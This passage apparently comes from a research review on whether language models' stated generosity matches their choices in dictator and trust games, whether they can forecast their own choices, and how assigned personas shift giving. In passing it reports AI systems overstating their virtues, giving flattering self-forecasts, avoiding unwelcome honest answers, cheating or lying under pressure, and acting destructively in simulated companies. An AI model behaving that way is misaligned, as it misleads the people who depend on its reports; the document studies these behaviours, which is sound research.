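The average gap was 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 16.7). For 18 of the 24 models, self-reported generosity exceeded the generosity of their choices by more than 5 points. The table shows a few of the results, with gaps calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Choices favouring others | Self-report | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
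| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.4% | 80.7% | −4.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 82.6% | +5.5 |
| Mistral Large | 72.9% | 92.2% | +19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.6% | 73.3% | +8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 45.2% | −17.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56.2% | 89.3% | +33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.4% | 57.2% | +8.7 |

Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap" and suggests that training may reward models for expressing good values but not for acting on them. Andric also lists a habit of agreeing as a possible explanation. The paper recommends that evaluators routinely report the calibration gap and treat a model as well calibrated if its gap is within 5 points either way.

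Across the 24 models, self-reports correlated with choices at .36 (95% confidence interval −.04 to .66), which was not statistically significant. Five models each picked the option that helped others 64.6% of the time, yet their self-reports ranged from 70.0% to 88.5%. The word-association score correlated with choices at .22, which was also not significant.

### The gap and the correlation answer different questions

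The gap measures whether models overrate their own generosity on average, while the correlation measures whether models that rate themselves higher also give more. Two invented groups of four agents show how much these measures can differ.

| | Self-reports | Choices favouring others | Average gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 70, 60, 50, 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 80, 70, 70, 80 | 0 | 0 |

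In the first group, every agent overstates its generosity by 20 points, so a researcher who knows this can predict each agent's choices exactly by subtracting 20 from its self-report. In the second group, self-reports and choices both average 75, but the agent with the lowest self-report gives as much as the one with the highest, and the self-reports are useless for telling the agents apart.

Someone choosing between models for a job that calls for generosity needs to know how well stated generosity correlates with actual sharing across models. Andric's headline figure is the gap between the two, which doesn't establish the paper's claim that what models say about their values "does not predict what they will do". That claim depends on the correlation, for which the evidence is much weaker.

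Andric calculates that, with 24 models, the study had a 71% chance of detecting a true correlation of .50. For a true correlation of .36, the chance falls to about 40%, and raising it to 80% would take roughly 58 models. Andric therefore warns against concluding that self-report and choices are unrelated. The interval is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one.

Removing a single model can also change the result. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is .44, which is statistically significant, without Grok 4 Fast, which rated itself at 89.3% but scored 56.2% on its choices. Leaving out gpt-oss-120b instead, which scored low on both, gives .24. Andric's own pilot is another reason for caution, since the word-association score correlated −.63 with choices across eight models but +.22 across 24.

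Taken at face value, a correlation of .36 is higher than any that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found between people's answers to an altruism questionnaire and their choices in games. In Andric's data, a self-report 10 points higher goes with choices that score about 3 points higher. That would be a real but small effect, leaving 87% of the variation between models unexplained.

### What the 11.9 points measure

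The gap is statistically solid but hard to interpret, because the two percentages are in different units. The 77.5% is a position on an agreement scale, and the 65.6% is a share of choices. Rating a statement 5.65 out of 7 does not commit a model to helping others in 77.5% of a particular set of scenarios. A model that answered 6 to every item would reach 70%, so a good part of the gap could come from models agreeing too readily.

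The share of generous choices also depends on how much the agent must give up to help in each scenario. As with the multiplier on gifts, the same agent may keep everything when helping means giving up a lot and give everything when it means giving up little. A researcher could therefore produce almost any calibration gap by choosing the mix of scenarios.

Andric's scenarios vary in this way. An agent that always prefers to split money evenly would take the even split of 10 dollars and count as altruistic. If the same agent had to choose between keeping 100 dollars and donating all of it, it might well keep the money and count as selfish. The drowning scenario has a different problem. Telling an untrained friend to wait for help may be the better advice, but Andric scores it as the self-focused choice.

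This objection matters less for the correlation, because all 24 models faced the same scenarios. A harsher set would lower every model's score but could leave their ranking mostly unchanged.

The framing also matters, because advising someone else can differ from deciding for oneself. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, several models recommended far smaller offers than they made as players. In Andric's scenarios, the friend owns the money and the model gives up nothing, even in the story. Andric acknowledges that the models are recommending altruism for others. A model that recommends keeping the 100 dollars may be putting the friend's interests first, which is arguably what an adviser should do.

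Many of the questionnaire items are also about advice, for example that the model usually encourages users to do small favours or that it often raises the possibility of donating to charity. This makes the questionnaire more like the choice task than it first appears, but it also makes both less informative about what an agent does with its own resources. An agent could give generously from its own budget and still let users decide what to do with theirs.

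The scores for individual models are also noisy. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 usable answers per model instead of the planned 51. That gives a standard error of about 7 points, or more if the three repeats of each scenario mostly produced the same answer, as one would expect at such a low temperature. A band of ±5 points therefore cannot reliably separate well-calibrated models from the rest. Andric speculates that Anthropic's training methods may produce better calibration, but the differences between providers were not significant, and only three of the models came from Anthropic.

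Even so, models probably describe themselves as more altruistic than they act, because the gap was consistently in that direction and both Salecha et al. and Okada et al. found that ratings drift strongly towards the desirable answer. The size of the gap depends on this questionnaire and these scenarios as much as on the models.

### Personality scores and behaviour in other tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested more broadly whether self-ratings predict behaviour. Twelve instruction-tuned models completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. They then did five kinds of task: flipping cards for points at the risk of hitting a bad one, associating social groups with good or bad words, stating their confidence in factual answers, reviewing that confidence afterwards, and answering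 moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed with them.

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict whether each trait should increase or decrease each behaviour. Extraversion, for instance, should increase risk-taking. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, when chance would give 50%.

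The largest models did better. The share of associations in the expected direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen3's share was clearly above chance. Self-ratings might become more informative as models improve, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

None of the tasks involves dividing anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about generosity. Agreeableness might predict giving even if it doesn't predict whether a model caves in to a user.

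The design also makes it hard for self-ratings to predict behaviour. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, using its answers under three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats, so the ratings had to predict differences in the same model's behaviour from one run to another. They also report that instruction tuning, the later training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduces the variability of ratings by about 40% for the Big Five traits. When a model rates itself almost identically every time, its ratings cannot explain changes in its behaviour. Andric's comparison between models avoids this problem but has only 24 data points.

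In a separate experiment, giving models a persona changed their self-ratings far more than their behaviour.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. Several groups have applied this distinction to language models, mostly to study values broader than generosity.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, including benevolence, power and security. The respondents also chose between courses of action in everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different value. Huang and colleagues then compared each respondent's ranking of the values in the questionnaire with the ranking implied by their choices. The average correlation was .32 for the models and .41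 for the people.

The link between declared values and choices is weak in people as well as in language models, and the difference between .32 and .41 is small. Some mismatch is unavoidable in people, because they gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time when a scenario came up twice in one session. When Huang and colleagues reworded the prompt, the models' choices hardly changed, while their questionnaire scores varied nearly four times as much. If only one of the two can be used to measure a model's values, choices are the steadier measure.

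The wording and format of the question can matter as much as the model. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, then to choose between actions in dilemmas where those values conflicted. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its value rankings from the two tasks had a correlation of about .2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about .7.

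Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced answers to abstract questions contain many weak preferences that amount to noise. The same reasoning applies to generosity, since a model that has to rate itself from 1 to 7 will produce a number even if nothing in its behaviour corresponds to it. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, which left so few choices that the ranking meant little, and the correlations fell to about zero or below.

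This makes any single figure for the link between what agents say and what they choose hard to trust, including Andric's .36. Andric forced a choice in the scenarios but allowed a middle rating of 4 on the questionnaire. That setup is closest to the one that gave Mahajan and colleagues their highest correlations.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) included equality and fairness among the preferences they tested. They asked models to endorse or reject a general principle in ten wordings, then put the models in specific situations where the principle favoured one option. Their deviation score is the difference between how often a model endorsed the principle and how often it followed it. A model that always endorses equal shares and picks the equal option in eight situations out of ten scores 0.2. On equality and fairness, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.20 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged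 0.25, lower than for any other category of preference. On reciprocity, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.62.

A high deviation does not always mean that a model is inconsistent. In one moral example, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the situations, saving five people requires sacrificing two. A model may reasonably accept the first and refuse the second. Some general questions are also about other people. In an example about dating, the first question is whether "people" care more about looks than money, and the model then chooses a partner as a character called Peter, whose preferences may differ from most people's.

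Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, raise the more basic objection that Gu and colleagues didn't measure revealed preferences, because a model that decides what to do in an imaginary trolley accident faces no consequences. By this standard, dictator games with imaginary money don't measure them either, and Andric's gap is between two kinds of statement.

In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models could pick a shorter or longer version of a job, and they chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

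The method Wang and colleagues used could be adapted to test whether an agent will do extra work to help someone else, though they didn't study generosity. An agent could choose between sorting 20 words for its own project and sorting 40, with the extra 20 helping someone else, and then do the work. It is an open question whether producing more text burdens a language model in any meaningful sense, and Wang and colleagues call it only the best available proxy. But the test would at least separate agents that do the extra work from agents that only say they would.

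Measuring generosity from an agent's choices instead of its statements does not solve every problem. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open-weight models 15 sets of simple choices, including allocations like those used to calculate the Social Value Orientation score. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each agent put on its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. The same agents then played a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss, and a game about a shared resource that players can exhaust.

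The weights estimated from the simple choices did not consistently predict play in the three games, but weights estimated from one game helped predict play in the others. Part of what researchers describe as a mismatch between words and deeds may therefore be a mismatch between simple choices and interactive ones, where an agent also has to plan ahead and respond to a partner.

The gap may be wider for agents that act with some independence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that scored well on tests of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively in simulated companies when they faced conflicting goals or social pressure. Those simulations were built to provoke bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence about ordinary sharing.

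### Making the question match the task

People's answers in a game best predict their behaviour outside it when the two situations are very similar, as in the dictator games with a charity and a bucket. The same should be true of an agent's statements. A researcher could remove several differences between Andric's questionnaire and scenarios.

| | Questionnaire | Scenarios | Matched version |
|---|---|---|---|
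| Who pays | Usually the user | The friend | The agent, in both |
| Cost of giving | Vague, such as "noticeable personal costs" | Different in each scenario | The same stated amount in both |
| Recipient | "Others", strangers, charities | A neighbour, a colleague, a stranger | The same recipient in both |
| Unit | Agreement from 1 to 7 | Share of choices | Number of choices out of 20 |

In a matched version, the researcher might ask: "You have 20 chances to keep 10 dollars or split it evenly with a stranger. How many times would you split it?" The agent then makes the 20 choices. If it answers 15 and splits the money 12 times, the gap is three choices out of 20, or 15 percentage points. Both numbers count splits, so the researcher can compare them without converting a rating from an agreement scale.

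The researcher should present the choices in separate conversations from the question. Gu and colleagues warn that a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier statements in the same chat, which would make those statements look more predictive than they are. The researcher should also vary the wording of the 20 choices and how much the agent gives up by sharing, because an agent at a low temperature may otherwise give the same answer 20 times. The question then has to cover that variety, for instance by asking separately about each amount.

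A researcher who still wants a general questionnaire should reverse-code half of its items or pair each item with an equally desirable statement about another trait. The results should include both the gap and the correlation, with intervals that reflect the number of scenarios as well as the number of agents. An agent answering a question as specific as the one about 10 dollars is predicting particular choices more than describing its character, and a model might be better at that than at rating its own generosity.

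## Whether an agent can forecast its own choices

A forecast is an agent's prediction of a specific choice that it, or a character it plays, will make. It is a fairer test of self-knowledge than a trait rating because the prediction and the choice share the same unit, recipient and cost, as with the matched question about splitting 10 dollars.

An agent's forecasts of its own choices show self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than an outsider's guesses. Most models give about half in the dictator game, so an agent that predicts it will give 50 dollars out of 100 will usually be right, but so will a person guessing about a model they have never used.

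### Forecasting how characters will play

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' forecasts with their play in the trust game. The agent was the sender and had 10 dollars, and any amount it sent was tripled. Three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B) played invented people with traits such as age, education and political views.

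The first experiment tested whether a model can predict which attributes make its characters send more. Mannekote and colleagues asked the model to act as a researcher and rank the levels of one attribute by how trusting people at each level are. One version of the prompt didn't mention the game, and another gave its full rules. A third gave the rules and asked for the average and spread of the dollar amounts people at each level would send. The same model then played 50 characters, and the team ranked the levels again by the average amount sent.

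To compare the two rankings, they used the Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of levels and d is the difference between a level's places in the two rankings. In one published forecast, extremely liberal characters send the most, followed by slightly liberal, slightly conservative and extremely conservative characters. If the two middle groups swapped places in actual play, the differences would be 0, 1, 1 and 0, and ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical rankings.

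The correlation doesn't measure how much an attribute matters, so the researchers also compared eta-squared, the share of the variation in sending that lies between the groups. In the same forecast, the groups send an average of 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5 dollars, with standard deviations of 2.5, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.5 and 100 people in each group. The variation between groups is 100 × (1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 500, and the variation within them is 99 × (2.5² + 2.2² + 1.8² + 1.5²), or about 1,641. Eta-squared is 500/2,141 = 0.23. If political views explained 10% of the variation in actual play, the discrepancy would be 0.13.

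The table shows the median Spearman correlation across attributes. For the last three rows, Mannekote and colleagues added a ranking to the prompt the model used when playing.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking made without the rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Ranking made with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollar estimates made with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
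| Own ranking added to the playing prompt | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered ranking added | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered ranking added | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Giving a model the rules beforehand did not help. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking for dollar estimates produces more accurate rankings, but the median for Llama 8B fell to zero. The dollar estimates also exaggerated the effects of personality. For openness to experience, the forecast eta-squared differed from the actual one by about 0.55 in all three models.

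Adding a model's own ranking to its prompt raised consistency from 0.50 to 0.80 in Llama 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 in Llama 8B, but eliminated it in Gemma. A model can become more consistent by following the ranking as an instruction, so the improvement is not evidence of self-knowledge. But the models did not follow every ranking equally well. When the researchers put altered rankings in the prompt, play mostly matched them less well than it had matched the models' own rankings when the prompt contained no ranking. Llama 8B matched a heavily altered ranking better than a slightly altered one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

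Fifty characters are too few for this kind of comparison. With five levels of education, there are only about ten characters per level, and chance alone would produce an eta-squared of about 4/49, or 0.08. Citizenship has only two levels, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. The scores also changed a lot when the starting sum rose from 10 to 100 dollars. Gemma's average correlation fell from 0.50 to −0.14, while Llama 8B's rose from around 0.5 to above 0.8.

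This experiment is also a rather indirect test of self-knowledge, because the model answers a question about people and then plays invented characters. A novelist could know the research on trust and still write characters who don't conform to it.

### Six rounds with one character

Mannekote and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a true forecast. The model predicted how much one character would send in each of six rounds, with the character starting every round with a fresh 10 dollars. The other player returned a fixed 1, 3 or 5 dollars, or everything it had received if that was less, and the forecasting prompt described this rule. The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and actual amounts.

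The paper prints forecasts for a 25-year-old Catholic man from Arkansas, but not the amounts he then sent. Against the player who returns 3 dollars, the forecasts were 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0. Suppose he actually sent 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 (these amounts are invented). The errors are 2, 2, 1, 0, 2 and 2, with a mean of 9/6 = 1.5 dollars on a 10-dollar scale. Forecasting 3 dollars in every round would have given a smaller mean error of 7/6, or about 1.17 dollars. Mannekote and colleagues do not compare their models with a simple rule like this, so it is unclear whether the forecasts were useful.

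Errors grew almost steadily as the forecast horizon lengthened from one round to six, except for Llama 8B against the players who returned 3 or 5 dollars, where errors stayed flat or fell slightly. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that uncertainty accumulates over a longer horizon. The other player's rule was fixed and known, so any such uncertainty was about the agent's own play. But the prompts also differed. While playing, the model was given the game history and reasoned step by step, whereas its forecasts started from a short description of the opponent.

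Some of the forecasts are also based on bad arithmetic. Against the player who returns 3 dollars, sending 1 dollar brings back 3, so a selfish sender should send exactly 1 dollar every time. But the printed forecast for round five includes the claim that sending nothing maximises earnings. If a model makes this mistake while forecasting but not while playing, it will mispredict its own choices for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge.

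All three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. Mannekote and colleagues expect that reasoning models might be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides some support for this. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 differently worded questions about every case, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number per case, representing the model's belief, predicted most of the held-back answers. For weaker models it predicted them much less well. However, these beliefs are about patients and games, and a model could hold them consistently while knowing little about itself.

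### Evidence that models know their tendencies

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, found a closer match between what a model expects and what it does. A trustworthiness prior is what a model with no evidence about the second player in a trust game expects that player to return. To measure it, they showed a model five past transactions and asked what fraction "player B" would return next. They generated five new random transactions from the answer, showed those to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. Five transactions carry little information, so the answers drift towards the model's prior.

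Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 play the second player itself after seeing one earlier transaction, in which someone sent x dollars and got y back. They predicted the share it would return with this formula:

predicted share = (α + y) / (α + β + 3x)

The prior is equivalent to having already observed α dollars returned and β dollars kept. People return 37% on average with a standard deviation of 11 points, which corresponds to α of about 6.3 and β of about 10.7. If the earlier player received 15 dollars and returned 9, the predicted return under the human prior is (6.3 + 9)/(6.3 + 10.7 + 15), or 48%, which lies between the prior average of 37% and the observed 60%.

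GPT-4.1's own prior predicted its choices with a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for the human prior and 0.161 for a prior that treats every share as equally likely. The advantage over the human prior is small, and GPT-4.1 had the most human-like prior of the 20 models, so the two priors could hardly have given very different predictions. A model such as GPT-5.2, which expected lower returns than people make, would be a better test. Because the question was about player B, the result shows that GPT-4.1 acts roughly as it expects others to act, not that it knows how it would act itself.

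Stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of either risk-seeking or cautious choices. The examples never described the tendency, but the models could afterwards say which one they had. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk-seeking fine-tuning with Gemma 2 9B. They asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and classified all its answers as self-aware. That model is smaller than the Gemma model that Mannekote and colleagues used, so size alone cannot explain why Mannekote and colleagues' models forecast badly.

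In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instilled much more detailed preferences in GPT-4o. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each character picks the option with the higher weighted total. They trained the model on 50 choices by each character without showing it the weights, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. Its reports correlated .54 with the weights that its choices implied. Reports from GPT-4o without the training correlated only .10 with those weights, so common sense about flats does not explain the result.

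Plunkett and colleagues also trained the model on correct reports for half the characters, which raised the correlation for the other half to .74. For new characters, whose preferences had not been trained into the model, the correlation rose from .46 to .71. The .46 is less impressive than it looks, because common sense is enough to guess, for example, that most buyers like a bigger flat.

A few months before Betley and colleagues' work, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Each model had to predict a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter or whether it would favour a wealth-seeking option. Without training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on its own past behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself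 correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time, and more examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it.

The advantage had limits. Models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user challenged it (74.5% against 76.5%).

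### Introspection or simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its own answer by silently computing the answer and then reading off the property. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would use information no outsider has, but argue that it isn't introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model predicts itself well because it has access to its own learned concepts, and that the results do not show awareness of its own processing.

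This dispute matters less than accuracy to someone who wants to know how an agent will divide a budget. A forecast from a silent run of the decision is as useful as one from insight into a generous character, but either has to be more accurate than an outsider's. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the same standard for reports about a model's internal state.

Untrained models have done badly by that standard. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could forecast how often they would do things such as cave in to a user, cheat on a task or lie under pressure. When a model saw only a description of the situation, its forecasts correlated .04 with its actual rates across conditions. When it saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to .24. But forecasts for "capable AI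 agents in general" predicted its behavior just as well, at .28, and the average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted it better, at .35.

Frontier models were not detectably better than small models at forecasting their own choices, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering forecast. On tests where a high rate is harmful, forecasts from a description were 15 points lower for "you" than for AI agents in general. None of the nine tests involved sharing, but the same bias would lead agents to forecast larger gifts than they make.

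### What separates the successes from the failures

The tendencies that models describe well are mostly ones researchers gave them, perhaps because fine-tuning installs the description together with the behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding a single vector to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, produced nearly the same self-descriptions as fine-tuning. The vectors for risky choices and for insecure code were unrelated, and a vector from one area had little effect in the other. So the models seem to have acquired a separate self-description for each tendency, not a general ability to observe themselves. Plunkett and colleagues concede that their results might have a similar explanation.

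Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, found the same contrast without fine-tuning. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, and the researchers put each description into another model's prompt to see whether that model would make the same choices as the one described on 110 questions. On average the descriptions did not help. But when a written policy had first told a model what to prefer, its self-description worked almost as well as the policy itself, which is unsurprising because the model could copy the gist of the policy from its prompt. When models read their own ordinary self-descriptions, their agreement with their usual choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the rankings that Mannekote and colleagues added to their prompts, the descriptions changed the models' behaviour more than they revealed it.

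The length of a model's output also matters. If models forecast by silent simulation, they should do best when the choice is a single word or number and worst when it comes at the end of a long process. Mannekote and colleagues had their models write out reasoning before each amount, over as many as six rounds, and a forecast would have had to anticipate all of it. The models' failures with stories and reviews in Binder and colleagues' study fit this explanation. However, it does not explain why Llama predicted its own short replies to a user's challenge no better than GPT-4o did.

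Training on forecasts made a large difference in both Binder and colleagues' and Plunkett and colleagues' experiments, and the models that Mannekote and colleagues tested had no such training. But when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour. The gains also did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

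It is therefore unclear whether an agent with no special training can forecast its gift in a dictator game. Its generosity comes from ordinary training, and self-descriptions are least accurate for behavior learned that way. But its choice can be a single number, and simulation should work best for answers that short. A researcher could ask for the forecast and the gift in separate conversations, have the agent answer each with only a number, and vary how much the recipient gets for each dollar given, so that the right forecast is not always 50.

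The same agent should also forecast what a capable AI agent in general would give. Suppose it gives 20, 50 and 80 dollars as the multiplier rises, and it had forecast 30, 50 and 70 for itself, a mean error of 6.7 dollars. If it forecast 50 each time for AI agents in general, that forecast misses its own gifts by 20 dollars on average, so its self-forecast has told the researcher something about the agent itself. If it forecast 30, 50 and 70 for AI agents in general too, the researcher has learned only what the agent expects of AI systems.

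## Testing whether an assigned generous disposition changes choices

In ratings and forecasts, an agent describes a disposition it already has. A developer can also assign a disposition by writing it into the agent's profile. To test whether the profile changes how the agent shares, a researcher can give one model the same allocation task under several profiles and compare the giving rates. Choosing the profiles is the hard part, because a profile can change how much an agent gives for reasons unrelated to generosity.

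### Five profiles to compare

If an agent gives more with a generous profile than with no profile, the cause might be the assigned generosity, but it might also be the longer prompt, having a character to play, or that character's likeability. An experiment with five groups of answers, called arms, can separate the effect of generosity from the other three.

| Arm | Example profile | What it is for |
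|---|---|---|
| No profile | None | Measures the default |
| Neutral | "You are Sam. You live in a mid-sized town, work in an office and take the bus every morning." | Shows the effect of playing any character |
| Irrelevant trait | "You are Sam. You are very tidy. You label your folders and clear your desk every evening." | Shows the effect of a marked, likeable trait |
| Generous | "You are Sam. You are very generous. You drive neighbours to hospital and help new colleagues after hours." | Tests added generosity |
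| Selfish | "You are Sam. You are very selfish. You refuse neighbours a lift and leave new colleagues to struggle." | Tests added selfishness |

The best estimate of the effect of generosity is the giving rate in the generous arm minus the rate in the irrelevant-trait arm. Gifts should be similar across the first three arms. If they aren't, the agent is responding to something other than the trait.

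Cook and colleagues found that Gemma 3 offered nothing in the plain dictator game but offered part of the pot when they gave it a persona. They drew 60 personas from a set of fictional Americans, such as Kayla, a married 54-year-old secretary who mentors younger colleagues, and did not select them for generosity. A researcher who had given Gemma 3 a generous profile and compared it only with the default would have attributed to generosity a change that an ordinary persona can also produce.

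The position of the profile can also affect offers. When Cook and colleagues moved the description between the system prompt and the user's message, Gemma 3's average offer changed by 18.5% of the pot. For the six other models in that comparison, the change was 3% or less. All five profiles should therefore be in the same position.

*Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) includes profiles that could be used for the irrelevant arm. They contain opinions written to have no bearing on personality, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza" and "Cats are easier to care for than dogs". The list also includes "Public transportation should be free", which is harmless in a test of extraversion but a poor choice in a test of generosity, because it is a view about how to share resources.

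The test includes a selfish prompt because generous and selfish prompts can change giving by very different amounts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, gifts under the two prompts differed by 27 points, but the generous prompt raised gifts only 2.7 points above the neutral prompt. The other nine tenths of the difference came from the word "selfish". Without the neutral prompt, a reader could easily take the 27 points as evidence that the word "generous" makes this model generous.

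### Profiles that give away the answer

A profile leaks when its wording nearly dictates the answer to the task. An agent whose profile contains the words "shares money freely" will probably make a large gift in a dictator game, but any agent that follows instructions would do the same with that profile. The result therefore shows only that the model can apply a phrase from one part of the prompt to another.

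In early work on assigned dispositions, the instructions often came close to stating the expected choice. The economist John Horton gave GPT-3.5 agents instructions such as "You only care about your own payoff" and then had them choose between two ways of dividing money. They mostly chose as instructed, as one would expect from a model that understood the instruction.

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave three versions of GPT-3.5 fuller roles as altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish characters, with a fifth role as a control. The agents played the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Altruistic agents gave and cooperated at least as much as cooperative agents, who did so more than the control. Selfish agents gave and cooperated less than the control, and competitive agents did so no more than selfish ones. This order is unsurprising,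 but the result was useful when it was unclear whether a language model could play a part in an economic game at all.

However, the roles included a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader". Philanthropists give money away, so a model that makes a large gift in that role is following the text almost literally. The roles also combined a trait with a job, so researchers cannot tell from the gifts which one the model used. Phelps and Russell proposed ten hypotheses and regarded three as convincingly supported, including that altruistic and cooperative agents cooperate more than selfish and competitive ones.

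To reduce leakage, a researcher can describe conduct that has nothing to do with dividing money, as in the profiles for Sam. The agent then has to infer a generous character from the lifts to hospital and apply it when dividing 100 dollars with a stranger. The word "generous" is a mild leak, so a stricter version describes only the conduct. If the effect remains without the trait's name or any word about money, giving or sharing, it does not depend on an overlap between the profile and the task.

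Yeh and colleagues came close to this design. They wrote short descriptions of people who are high or low in three of the six broad traits in the HEXACO personality model. The honesty-humility profile contained sentences such as "You are honest in your interactions" and described someone who obeys the law and has no interest in a lavish lifestyle. It did not mention sharing. The agent then divided 100 dollars of rewards between itself and a coworker.

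Instead of writing a separate profile for each strength of a trait, Yeh and colleagues combined the high and low profiles with a number, λ. At each step the program scores every possible next token t as follows and turns the scores into probabilities:

score(t) = P_high(t) + λ × (P_high(t) − P_low(t))

P_high(t) is the probability of token t under the high profile, and P_low(t) is its probability under the low profile. A positive λ favours tokens that are more likely under the high profile, and a strongly negative λ favours tokens that are more likely under the low one.

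The size of the gift correlated .74 with λ for honesty-humility, .49 for agreeableness and −.03 for emotionality. Emotionality serves as an irrelevant control trait, so its near-zero correlation is good evidence that the other two results come from the content of the profiles and not from the scoring method. The three traits rank in the same order in studies of people, though a model may have learned that order from those studies.

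The correlations are weaker evidence about moderate levels of a trait than the method's name suggests. At λ = 0 the formula uses only the high profile, and at λ = −1 only the low one. Yeh and colleagues used values from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, so every setting except 0 exaggerates the contrast beyond what either profile produces alone. This may also be why the .74 correlation is so much higher than any that Thielmann and colleagues found between traits and play in people, whose traits vary only within the natural range.

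When a profile describes only unrelated conduct, a small effect is hard to interpret. People's helpfulness in daily life only weakly predicts how much they give in games, so an agent that played Sam realistically might give only a little more than the tidy character. The agent may have failed to take on the trait, or it may have accurately reflected how generous people divide windfalls. Testing one profile that names the trait and another that describes only conduct at least shows how much of the effect depends on the name.

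### Checking that the agent registered the trait

If a generous profile has no effect on gifts, the agent may have ignored the profile or failed to infer the trait from it. In a manipulation check, the researcher gives the agent the same profile in a separate conversation and asks it to rate its generosity and several other traits. The researcher can conclude that the agent inferred the trait but did not act on it only if the profile changes the generosity ratings but not the gifts.

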